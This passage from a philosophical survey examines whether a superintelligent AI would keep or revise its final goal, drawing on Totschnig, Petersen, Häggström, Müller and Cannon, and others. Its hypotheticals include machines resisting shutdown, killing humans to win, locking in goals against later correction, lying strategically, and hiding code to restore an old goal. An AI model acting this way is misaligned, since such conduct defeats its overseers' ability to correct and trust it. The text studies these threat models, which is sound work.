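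Totschnig accepts that messiness probably helps explain some changes in human goals. He denies that it explains all of them, because people also reorient their lives when they change their view of where value comes from.

Kate could give up surgery for a reason because she had several conflicting ends and no fixed scale for comparing them. That lack of order may be what makes revision possible. An engineer who wanted a predictable machine would call it a defect and try to leave it out. If the engineer succeeded, the machine might never change its goal, as the finality argument predicts. That wouldn't mean Kate had shown less self-government than the machine, because a feature that is a fault in a tool can be useful to someone who has to work out how to live.

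The other objection is that willingness to reconsider one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Anyone who wanted to turn the whole universe into office supplies would seem mad to us. Totschnig quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who saw hints that more intelligent agents are more inclined to change their goals in response to new insights. Bostrom answers that a machine may think very differently from us and value as consistency what we dislike as obstinacy. He and Yudkowsky warn against attributing human peculiarities to rational agents in general.

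Totschnig thinks the warning is sound but hard to apply, because we know only one kind of general intelligence and can't easily tell which of its features are peculiar to us. He also thinks his opponents make the opposite mistake of imagining a future general intelligence as if it were one of today's programs, which blindly carries out whatever task its makers gave it.

### A goal's meaning depends on what the agent believes

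Totschnig mainly objects to the separation of goals from beliefs. He argues that a general intelligence would keep learning about everything, including the things mentioned in its goal, so what it learned could affect what the goal means. He admits that existing machines seem to support the separation. Engineers could program a self-driving car to take people safely to their destinations or to knock over stop signs, and its knowledge of roads would serve either goal. But such a car knows only about traffic, so nothing it learns could affect what its goal means.

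He takes his first example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that the seemingly simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves a lot open. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they would snap at a touch. A harder question is whether an object counts if it looks like an ordinary paperclip but nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more such objects. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has much less reason to destroy us.

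Petersen allows for an exception. The makers might describe the object by its alloy, shape and size, with a tolerance for each, and never mention what it is for. A superintelligence with that goal might have nothing to reinterpret, and Petersen says we would then "still be in serious trouble".

Totschnig thinks the exception is unnecessary, because technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories behind these terms turned out to be wrong or confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its goal or abandon it as meaningless.

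Totschnig compares this to being given a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Suppose one of those chemists had built a machine to collect as much phlogiston as possible, and the machine discovered oxygen. If it read its goal as the chemist did, it would conclude that there was nothing to collect. If it read the goal as he would have with our knowledge, it would have to work out what he would then have wanted. Totschnig likens the choice to the long dispute over how to read an old constitution. Bostrom had also noticed the problem. He wrote that an AI might go through "ontological crises" in which its old ways of thinking about values proved confused, but he hoped that its final value would stay essentially the same and only become better understood.

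If the phlogiston machine wanted phlogiston only because the chemist did, its final goal was to please the chemist, and it still has that goal. If it wanted phlogiston for its own sake, it has no deeper purpose to guide its choice of a new goal, so it could switch to oxygen or heat, or stop altogether. Learning about the world can therefore deprive an agent of its goal, but the agent needs something else to give it a reason for choosing the next one.

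### Is reinterpreting a goal revising it?

A small calculation shows how far reinterpretation can go without touching the agent's underlying standard. Petersen describes a method, which Bostrom took from Daniel Dewey, for machines whose makers can't write the goal out in full. The machine considers many candidate utility functions, estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and averages them:

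V(a) = Σ P(U) × U(a)

Here U(a) is the value of action a according to one candidate, and P(U) is the probability that this candidate is right. Suppose there are only two candidates. One counts everything shaped like a paperclip, and the other counts only clips that somebody could use. Converting the Earth would yield 1,000 clips by the first count and 0 by the second, while running an ordinary factory would yield 100 by either. If the machine thinks the candidates are equally likely, it converts the Earth:

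Convert the Earth: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500

Run the factory: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

Now suppose it reads some philosophy of language and becomes 95% sure that a paperclip has to be usable. It runs the factory:

Convert the Earth: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0 = 50

Run the factory: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 100 = 100

The machine's behavior has changed completely, to everyone's benefit, but it has never evaluated whether paperclips are worth making. It still uses the same formula and decides which candidate is right by whatever test its makers built in. Petersen admits that how anyone could specify that test is a mystery. The test may not always settle the matter, and then the machine has to make its goal more definite by itself, much as Kate did when she decided what helping the sick would mean for her. That is a modest form of revision, but it doesn't include judging a goal to be bad, which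 the autonomy claim requires.

Totschnig anticipates the objection that the goal has nominally stayed the same. He answers that an agent that keeps reinterpreting its goal is, for all practical purposes, determining by itself what the goal will be. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to control the machine. Humans have held an enormous variety of worldviews, he says, and a superhuman machine's might be stranger than any of them, so its makers can't predict how it will interpret their words. The answer is less convincing as a claim about self-government. A machine that settled every ambiguity by tossing a coin would be just as unpredictable, and nobody would call it autonomous for that reason.

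The unpredictability also makes it harder to accept his conclusion that the fear of a paperclip machine "and similar monsters" is unfounded. If we can't foresee how the machine will understand "paperclip", we can't rule out a definition under which the Earth is raw material.

The finality argument might even apply to reinterpretation. A machine that now counts every clip-shaped object as a paperclip could foresee that studying philosophy might lead it to count fewer of them. That would mean fewer paperclips by its present definition, so it has a reason to lock in that definition before it reads more. It could do this for the question of whether a paperclip must be usable, because it can already see both readings. It could hardly protect itself against a revolution in physics, because it can't describe its goal in terms of a theory it doesn't have yet, and refusing to learn any physics would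 make it worse at making paperclips.

### Petersen's route from learning to ethics

Totschnig thinks we can't say where the learning would end, but Petersen thinks it might well end in ethics. He starts from the difficulty of writing out a complex goal in full. If the makers can't do it, the machine has to learn its final goal. That seems impossible, because any standard the machine used to correct its goal would be its real final goal. Petersen calls this old puzzle "Hume's dilemma." He answers that the standard can be coherence, which is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

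Petersen's human example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's story who comes to value warm company over money. Petersen sees no sharp line between finding the means to a vague end and finding out what one's end really is. This applies to Scrooge even if he wanted happiness all along and only found a better means to it, because happiness is too vague to have guided him.

Petersen then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. He borrows Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little on anaesthetic, Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her present and future selves are working against each other, and he thinks her plans are plainly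 incoherent.

Software can copy and alter itself so easily that it may find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. A coherent machine will therefore try to pass its goal on to both, in what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread". Petersen adds that the thread also runs back to the machine's human designers, who passed their purposes on to it. The machine should consult those purposes when it works out its own goal, and it will see that its designers wanted useful paperclips. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, the machine will notice that she got her aims from other people. It will end up seeking a coherent view of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

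The backward step, from successors to predecessors, is the hardest to accept. Someone who wants her descendants to keep the family farm doesn't therefore have a reason to do whatever her ancestors wanted. The machine influences its successors because they will serve its goal, and pleasing its predecessors doesn't serve that goal in the same way. Petersen's argument works better for a machine that hasn't yet settled what its goal is, since the designers' intentions are then good evidence of what they were trying to say. But the machine must already care about what the designers meant, not just what they wrote.

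Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument depends on many plausible claims all being true. For example, if six independent claims each have a probability of 0.82, the probability that all six are true is about 0.3.

### Must every goal rest on a further value?

Totschnig's second argument, which he believes is incontrovertible, is about whether the agent thinks its goal is valid. It has three premises:

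1. A general intelligence understands what goals are, and that it has one.
2. A goal has authority only if it serves some value or principle.
3. An agent that understands this will pursue a goal only if it recognises a value that supports it.

A general intelligence will therefore keep the goal its makers gave it only if it finds a value that supports that goal. This is much closer than reinterpretation to what the autonomy claim requires, because the agent could judge its whole goal baseless and drop it for that reason.

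Premise 2 conflicts with the usual meaning of "final goal", which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If paperclips had to serve some further value, they would be a means to that value or a part of it. If that value also needs a further value to support it, the series never ends. If it doesn't, Totschnig has to explain why a value can stand on its own but a goal can't, since the machine could hold paperclips as its value.

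People don't seem to consider every goal baseless just because no further principle supports it. A mother may be unable to name a principle that her love for her daughter serves, but she won't love her daughter any less. She may also know that evolution gave her this attachment because it helped her ancestors' genes survive, and regard that as an interesting fact about how she came to care. A general intelligence might take the same attitude to the fact that an engineer made it care about paperclips.

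Totschnig replies that values must come from somewhere, and he distinguishes four views of their source: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will. In a 2019 paper he argued that a general AI should be expected to change its original goal on any of these views. This is easiest to see for the first two, since neither the world nor reason provides an obvious ground for valuing paperclips. It is less obvious for the other two, because a machine that looks for values in its own history will find engineers who wanted paperclips, and a machine that has to choose its own values may choose the goal it already has.

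Premise 3 also requires that understanding what makes a goal valid would move the machine to act. Whether it would is a more general form of the old question of moral motivation. Totschnig writes of a general AI "adopting" the goal that appears valid to it, as if it first existed without a goal and then chose one. A new employee can consider a job description and adopt its goals because she arrives with goals of her own. The paperclip machine has had its goal from the start, and anything it does about the goal's validity will have to come from motives it already has.

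This doesn't refute the intelligence claim. Totschnig makes it quite plausible that a general intelligence could ask whether its goal is valid and would know what philosophers have said about the question. But he needs a further argument to show that it would treat a negative answer as a reason to stop pursuing the goal.

### Dennis on imperfect reasoners

Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal issue. She finds it hard to imagine something superintelligent that couldn't widen its idea of a paperclip, but she isn't convinced that this proves such a thing impossible. She does expect AIs to change their goals, mostly because they will reason imperfectly. No computer can evaluate every possible action in a reasonable time, and a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality.

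An AI with an imperfect model might change its utility function by accident, but Dennis also expects some deliberate changes. Designers can build an AI that doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected utility. An AI that is short of time may accept an action that is good enough. One that takes account of risk may prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected utility. One that reasons with logical rules may prefer any action that satisfies a rule to one that doesn't, no matter how high the second action's reward is.

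Suppose the paperclip machine accepts the first plan it finds that should yield at least 900 paperclips. It first considers replacing its goal with a simpler one, which would free some memory and should yield 950 paperclips. Keeping the goal should yield 1,000, but the machine accepts the replacement, fully understanding the consequences, because 950 is enough. The finality argument doesn't apply, because this machine doesn't always take the action that best serves its goal.

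Dennis recognises that someone could describe all these methods as approximations to maximising a more complicated utility function. But she thinks such a function is so hard to calculate with that designers have to use something simpler. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that real machines would keep their goals as reliably as the theorems suggest. It gives less reason to think they would be self-governing, because the machine in the example gave up its goal to save memory, without finding anything wrong with the goal, and a change made by mistake is only goal drift.

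Dennis also describes a route to full autonomy that doesn't need the final goal to change. Her machine with the fixed purpose of serving humanity would have a hierarchy of utility functions, in which the higher ones choose among the lower ones. She thinks many lay people would call it fully autonomous, although she expects Totschnig to object that the function at the root never changes.

Dennis grants the objection for the sake of argument and asks whether the machine's values could be something other than a function. Some researchers already write values as explicit rules. Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor" that applies the laws of war and can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target. Paul Bremner and colleagues extended the idea with a system that can also make a robot consider further options. Neither system changes the machine's goals, but Dennis can imagine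 a similar one that would select a different utility function whenever the current one conflicted with the rules.

This is a problem for anyone who says that an immutable root function rules out full autonomy. Suppose two machines drop and adopt goals in exactly the same circumstances, one because of a function at the top of its hierarchy and the other because of a set of written rules. Dennis thinks it illogical to call only the second fully autonomous. Totschnig could say that neither is, because people gave both of them their values and an autonomous agent must find its own. Dennis can't tell whether Totschnig means this. If he does, Totschnig has to explain why it matters who supplied the values, as Mele tried to do with Ann and Beth. He would also have to explain why an agent that discovered unchangeable values for itself would be autonomous, even though it could no more revise them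 than an agent that was given them.

### Taking ourselves as the standard

Pär Segerdahl, a philosopher who writes for The Ethics Blog, welcomes Totschnig's criticism of rigid goals but doubts the picture Totschnig offers instead. He says people project images of themselves onto AI. In his view, the paperclip story uses the wrong image, today's machines, and Totschnig seems to correct it with a better one, a human being who reconsiders her goals as she learns. Segerdahl suspects that finding the right human image for future AI has become a goal of the whole discussion, and asks whether that goal should itself be "reconsidered self-critically".

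His doubt affects the other side too. The perfectly consistent agent of the finality argument comes from economics, where it began as an idealised picture of human choice. Defenders of the intelligence claim, meanwhile, can't give up the comparison with humans altogether, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do. From that definition they can argue that such a machine could follow an argument against its goal as well as we can, but they can't assume it would share our restlessness, boredom or fear of having wasted our lives, which may have a lot to do with why people act on such arguments.

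## Whether a superintelligence would use the power, 2021 to 2024

A machine might understand an argument against its goal as well as any human and still keep pursuing the goal. From 2021 the debate turned to whether it would. Müller and Cannon expected a general intelligence to reflect on its goals and possibly revise them. Häggström replied that it would hardly ever have a reason to revise them.

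### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon compare two soldiers. The foot soldier has orders, and he uses his wits to carry them out and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the battle changes, she decides which parts of it matter, and she may see that it is better to lose the battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon call the range of things an agent treats as relevant its frame, and they think moving between narrow and wide frames is an important feature of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child changes frames when she decides that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and lets the child win.

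They argue that a dangerous machine would need this ability too. A program that only searches for good moves on a Go board threatens nobody, however well it plays. It becomes a threat when it considers the world beyond the board. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and list the thoughts that people who fear such machines expect it to have:

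- I can win if I rob a bank and bribe my opponent.
- I can't win if someone turns me off.
- I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances.

Other thoughts are supposedly inaccessible to the same machine:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.
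- Some goals are better than others.

Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out the first list would stop before the second. They consider that stopping point arbitrary, and conclude that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine with intelligence broad enough to escape human control could also reflect on its goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds only for skill at finding means.

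The examples of the general and the chess player don't quite match the machine's case. The general gives up a battle to win the war, so her wider frame changes her means but not her goal. The chess player does give up winning, but only because she also cares about the child. A machine whose only final goal is to win at Go would have to step outside everything it cares about, which neither woman does.

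The two philosophers invited criticism on the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and one commenter suggested a way to imagine being the Go machine. In this scenario, you know for certain that everyone on Earth is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. The prisoners will go free if White wins a certain game of Go, but will be tortured for ever if Black wins. You would bribe the character playing Black without hesitation. You would understand perfectly well the idea that honest play is more honourable, but it wouldn't interest you.

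The commenter had to change your beliefs to produce this effect, while the Go machine differs from you in what it cares about. But the story does suggest that the line between the lists isn't arbitrary, since only the thoughts on the first list help the machine get what it wants. Müller replied to the same commenter that, under the orthogonality thesis as he and Cannon read it, a machine cannot even consider whether a world of pleasure is better than a world of pain. Another commenter answered that the thesis isn't about what agents can consider, and that they can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

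### Four ways to keep a goal

Müller and Cannon give their opponents four possibilities: the machine cannot reflect on its goals, it can but does not, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but fails to act on the new goals. Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with the plain fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström rejects the first possibility because the ability to reason about goals is part of superintelligence by definition. A LessWrong commenter offered a counterexample, AIXI-tl, a version of the theoretical agent AIXI that would still need far more computation than our universe allows. The commenter called it "unambiguously superintelligent" and said its goal never changes. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about goals at all, and Müller and Cannon had already written that such systems have no room for revising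 them. The dispute depends on what counts as general intelligence. If AIXI-tl qualifies, the intelligence claim is false. If it doesn't, the claim can stand, but a machine could then be enormously dangerous without being generally intelligent.

The second possibility is partly a question of which goals we mean. Häggström expects a superintelligence to think about its instrumental goals all the time, because choosing them well is a large part of being intelligent. He is much less sure how often it would think about its final goal. Humans stand back from their lives more than other animals do, and if we extrapolated "wildly", as he puts it, a superintelligence might do so even more. But he thinks the answer may depend on details of the design that its makers are free to choose. The LessWrong commenter with the prison story added that a machine might simply be busy. It could destroy all life,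 fill the galaxies with computers and prove every theorem about Go, and only after 30 million years stop to reflect and notice that Go doesn't matter after all. (The commenter didn't expect this to happen.)

Häggström's main answer is the third possibility. According to the finality argument, a machine that reflected on its goal would nearly always decide to keep it. The Go machine can consider whether promises are worth keeping for their own sake, but it can't conclude that they are, because its only standard is the number of games won. Similarly, we can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but becoming cleverer wouldn't make us more likely to believe it.

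Müller conceded something close to this in the LessWrong thread. A commenter had argued that people only ever change intermediate goals, and Müller replied that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another. He wrote that perhaps an agent needs some immovable goal "to judge anything at all". This is the old regress of standards, which Richardson answered by saying that an agent can judge each of its ends by the others. That answer is available to humans but not to a machine with one precise goal.

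Häggström replied to Lindenfors that a paperclip maker which switched to a worthier goal never had the simple goal in the first place. He admitted that this argument was circular. Someone who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent machine would outgrow a simple goal won't accept it, and Häggström agrees that this person would be right if a certain kind of moral truth existed.

He rules out the fourth possibility by defining an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. A machine that judged its goal worthless but kept pursuing it would then belong under the third heading, because it would not have revised the goal, even though it had judged against it. Müller and Cannon take that case more seriously and compare it to weakness of will, but they doubt whether an AI could have moral insight with no moral motivation. They also ask whether a machine with no motivation at all would be dangerous.

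Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes the same distinction between having a capacity and using it. He grants Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but says it might have no motive to change it. In Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that nobody can align an artificial general intelligence with human values, because its intelligence would bring the freedom to reject whatever values it was given. The distinction applies here too, since the machine might have that freedom and never use it. An engineer who wanted a guarantee of alignment would still be right to worry, but judging the odds would require knowing what could lead the machine to use its freedom.

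The remaining objection is that some people do change their final goals. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want. Dung offers two other replies. The first is that our final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But this changes the meaning of "final goal". A mother cares about her daughter for the daughter's sake, whatever drive lies behind it, and people seem to revise concerns of this kind. Dung's second reply is that humans and machines are very different, so intelligence and final goals might vary independently in machines even if they don't in us. This is more plausible, but it means we can't settle the matter by looking at people.

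### When the old goal recommends a new one

Häggström allows one class of exceptions, in which the machine changes its final goal because doing so serves the old one. In his example, an even more intelligent machine, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maker and reads its source code. It threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the same goal. In return, it promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, while the two of them look after ecosystems elsewhere. The paperclip maker calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

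How firmly it believes the threat makes a difference. Suppose it could make 10^18 paperclips if left alone, and that there is a probability b that the captor is bluffing and would let it go. If it trusts the promise of the heap, its options are worth:

Obey: 10^17

Refuse: b × 10^18 + (1 − b) × 0

It should obey if b is below 0.1 and refuse if b is higher. Häggström notes that the ultimatum does not seem to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a recent and controversial account of rational choice. Roughly, such an agent picks the policy that does best given that others can predict it. A captor that foresees a refusal gains nothing by making the threat.

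The machine now has exactly the goal that Lindenfors thought it should recognize as worthwhile, but it adopted that goal without recognizing its worth. It would have adopted the goal of destroying ecosystems just as readily for the same heap.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many more cases, including promises, threats, negotiations and blackmail. For example, a promise could lead a machine to change its goal. Suppose a paperclip machine makes 1,000 paperclips if Alice cooperates and 400 if she doesn't, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its output by 100. Once she has cooperated, it does better by keeping the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine makes 400. Now suppose it first rewrites its utility function, where she can see, so that breaking a promise counts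 as badly as losing 500 paperclips. After she cooperates, giving her the reward is worth 900 to it and cheating her is worth only 500. Alice can see that it will give her the reward, so she cooperates and it makes 900 paperclips. By its old function, 900 is better than 400, so the machine has reason to make the change.

The same reasoning doesn't support complete honesty. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An honest machine would announce that its castle was strong if it was, so the attacker could infer from silence that the castle was weak. If a machine loses 100 when its castle is destroyed and 10 when its fields are raided, the honest machine loses 50 on average, and a machine that everyone knows to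 be a liar loses 10.

Changes like these normally require that the machine expects to do better by its old function, that it cares how other agents treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. A machine more powerful than everyone else would therefore have no reason of this kind to change. Miller and colleagues accordingly distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any intelligence and goal can go together in any environment, from a weak one, on which they can go together in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong thesis. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes that an agent's expectations about the world don't depend on how it has modified itself, and here other agents treat the machine differently because it has changed.

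A machine whose goal is to increase the number of paperclips, and which expects to meet hostile agents, could visibly change itself so that the existence of green paperclips causes it enormous harm. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these would count toward its original goal as much as any others.

A series of such changes can go badly wrong even if the agent makes each one to serve its current goal. For example, a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine might each be able to make 80 of their favourite object alone. They agree to value both objects equally, and expect to make 100 of each together. Then they unexpectedly meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. War would leave 30 of each object, and surrender would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared goal gives half a point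 for each object, so war is worth 30 points and surrender 150. They surrender, and the machine that originally wanted paperclips now wants there to be none.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine should have protected itself at the first step by also making itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse by its original goal. It might also try to hide a program that would restore the old goal once its partners trusted it. But its partners will look for such tricks, and so will the machine itself after its goal changes. In the story that opens their paper, a machine that now cares about humanity searches its own code for anything its earlier self may have planted there, because returning to its old goal would be a disaster by its new one.

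Bostrom had listed some of these exceptions in 2012. An agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others will deal with it, or change its goals because other agents have preferences about them. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. His human example is someone who decides to have a child because she predicts she will come to value it for its own sake, even though she may not particularly like children now. He suggests she may already want to be a person who cares about someone in that way, or may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which come with the new goal.

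These cases show that a rational agent won't always keep its final goal, but they give little support to the idea that it would govern itself by revising its goals. Neither the kidnapped machine nor the one that learns to keep promises ever judges paperclips to be a bad goal. Each chooses a new goal to serve the old one, as Schmidtz's Kate chose surgery in order to have a career. Kate could later question surgery in light of her other goals, but a machine that has switched from one precise goal to another is no better able to question the new goal than it was to question the old one.

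### What a moral truth would have to do

A machine with one goal could judge that goal to be bad only by a standard that doesn't come from it. Häggström thinks the most promising candidate is an objective moral truth, and he sets out three things that would have to hold:

1. There is a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's goals.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
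3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it will act on it.

He calls the combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the Go machine learns that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. It can accept either as fact and carry on, since its goal is to win at Go. A LessWrong commenter who believes in moral truth made the same point about the paperclip maker. It could work out that making paperclips is wrong, and this wouldn't change what it does.

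Häggström concedes that if all three conditions hold, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon fails. The paperclip maker would then probably give up its goal, as Lindenfors expected. Häggström is sceptical, and remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter worked for the good. That may be a reason to doubt the conditions, but it doesn't refute any of them.

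Philosophers are divided over these conditions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the first condition. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or some motivation to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

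Dung thinks that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, people who could be professors of moral philosophy and give excellent ethical advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually agree that such people could exist. They deny only that amoralists sincerely judge that they ought to do anything, because they don't count a judgement as moral unless it motivates. So if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and kept turning people into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

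The reply also shows a tension between the second and third conditions. The more closely we tie moral knowledge to motivation, the more an agent needs besides intelligence to count as having it. Bostrom allowed for this in 2012. Even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, he wrote, an agent might be flawless at choosing means and lack some faculty that full understanding requires. But such a machine would be a poor example of an unused power to revise goals. If it can't make a genuine moral judgement, it can't judge its goal to be morally bad, so it lacks part of the power. Dung's point here helps those who fear the paperclip machine more than those who believe it has the full capacity and doesn't use it.

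Intelligence and good motives may tend to go together, even if nothing guarantees it. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. In a summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring what it ought to do. The evidence is also about human beings, nearly all of whom grew up caring about other people to some extent. It may show that intelligence helps people act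 on that care, but it can't show that intelligence would produce the care in a machine that had none.

In favour of the thesis, Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise its score on a reward function that people specify. Engineers can train a system to excel at almost any such function, including very silly ones, as long as rewards aren't too rare. Dung leaves open whether training on so many different functions could also produce the broad abilities a superintelligence needs. If only some of them could, intelligence would restrict goals, but the restriction would come from training and wouldn't require the machine to reflect on anything.

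Even if machines did act on moral truth, the result might not be good for us. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction is the best outcome. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that morality consists in maximising pleasure, which would give it a strong moral reason to convert our brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

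Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, ask what engineers should build, rather than what intelligence would bring by itself. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, so that they have an incentive to ask us and to let us switch them off. Wright and Sparks object that people sometimes want things that aren't good. They think a machine should judge for itself which ends are worth adopting, and that a machine with sophisticated means to pointless ends isn't really intelligent. They don't ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, because machines may never be capable of the freedom it requires.

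Wright and Sparks's proposal doesn't depend on whether we call the paperclip machine intelligent, which wouldn't change what the machine does anyway. Häggström suspects that a machine's makers can decide whether it reflects on its final goal. If so, they could try to build one that does. They would then have to make it sensitive to good reasons, and specifying that sensitivity seems at least as hard as specifying a good goal. They would also be taking a side on whether there are reasons that don't depend on what an agent already cares about.

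### One stable goal, several or none

If a machine kept revising its goal, its successive goals would form a path through the space of possible goals. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, asks where such paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly every goal is a possible stopping point, so a machine could start with almost any goal and keep it. If the Tall Order holds, the only stopping point is the goal that morality prescribes. There might also be no stopping point, in which case the machine would never stop revising its goal.

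Häggström also considers a middle case, in which only a limited number of goals are stable. A LessWrong commenter illustrated it with an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more and more intelligent. Each might drop many confused opinions without changing sides, because history, not logic, determined which country each loved. Someone who eats meat but claims to care equally about all creatures might be less stable, since reflection would push her to give up one or the other. In this case, reflection rules out many goals, and which of the remaining ones an agent ends up with depends on where it started.

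One of the authors wrote in the same thread that he and his colleague might be assuming that the results of reflection are not random. A commenter objected that this isn't enough, because machines could all move predictably towards a goal based on the view that humans are evil beings who enslaved them. A goal can also be stable for reasons unrelated to its merits. Another commenter pointed out that a machine might stop revising its goals because a fault had left it unable to, just as people become set in their ways.

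Miller and colleagues describe how competition, rather than moral truth or reflection on what is worthwhile, could lead machines to a single goal. They imagine many machines with the same technology competing for scarce resources. A slight disadvantage is fatal, and the machines cannot agree to limit the competition. Every day each machine meets another at random, and the two can cooperate reliably only if their utility functions show that they intend to. Let p be the share of its utility function that a machine devotes to making others treat it well. If a larger p always brings in more resources and many machines are struggling to survive, p will rise towards 1 in all the survivors. A former paperclip maker would keep only a small share for paperclips, though probably not zero if it had protected its original goal. The machines might still not converge on one goal. If aggressive machines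 do best against passive ones and worst against each other, both kinds could persist.

Häggström thinks that if there are several stable goals, people who want safe AI should find out which of them are good, then start the machine with a goal that it would eventually revise into one of those. This would be less demanding than getting the goal exactly right at first, since the machine would correct some of its makers' mistakes. But the makers would have to foresee where its reflection would lead, and Deutsch and Totschnig think nobody can do that for a general intelligence.

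## Whether giving up a goal is irrational, 2025 and 2026

Most critics of the finality argument looked for something that would lead a rational agent to change its goal, such as a discovery, a threat or a moral truth. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) asked what would be wrong with an agent that simply gave up its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, they concluded that this need not be irrational in the sense Omohundro and Bostrom meant.

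That sense is means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends. Ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for reasons, as Kate did when she gave up surgery. An agent with ends-rationality could drop a goal because it might find reasons against it. Southan and his co-authors set this possibility aside, since people who fear the paperclip machine usually assume that it can't assess its ends. They asked whether abandoning paperclips would be irrational for such a machine by the standard of means-rationality alone.

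### What taking the means requires

Suppose Marian intends to paint a wall blue and knows that she can't do it unless she buys paint. If she keeps the intention and never buys any, she has gone wrong somewhere. Philosophers disagree about exactly what rationality demands of her:

Narrow scope: if she intends the end, rationality requires her to take the means.

Wide scope: rationality requires that, if she intends the end, she takes the means.

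On the narrow-scope reading, Marian must buy paint for as long as she intends to paint the wall. On the wide-scope reading, she must not both intend to paint the wall and fail to buy paint, so she can either buy the paint or give up the plan. Many people prefer the wide-scope reading because of the politician who can stay in power only by killing his rival. The narrow-scope reading would require him to plan the murder for as long as he intends to stay in power, while the wide-scope reading lets him resign.

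On either reading, someone who has already given up a goal doesn't violate the requirement. Once Marian no longer intends to paint the wall, the narrow requirement doesn't apply to her, and she meets the wide one without buying anything.

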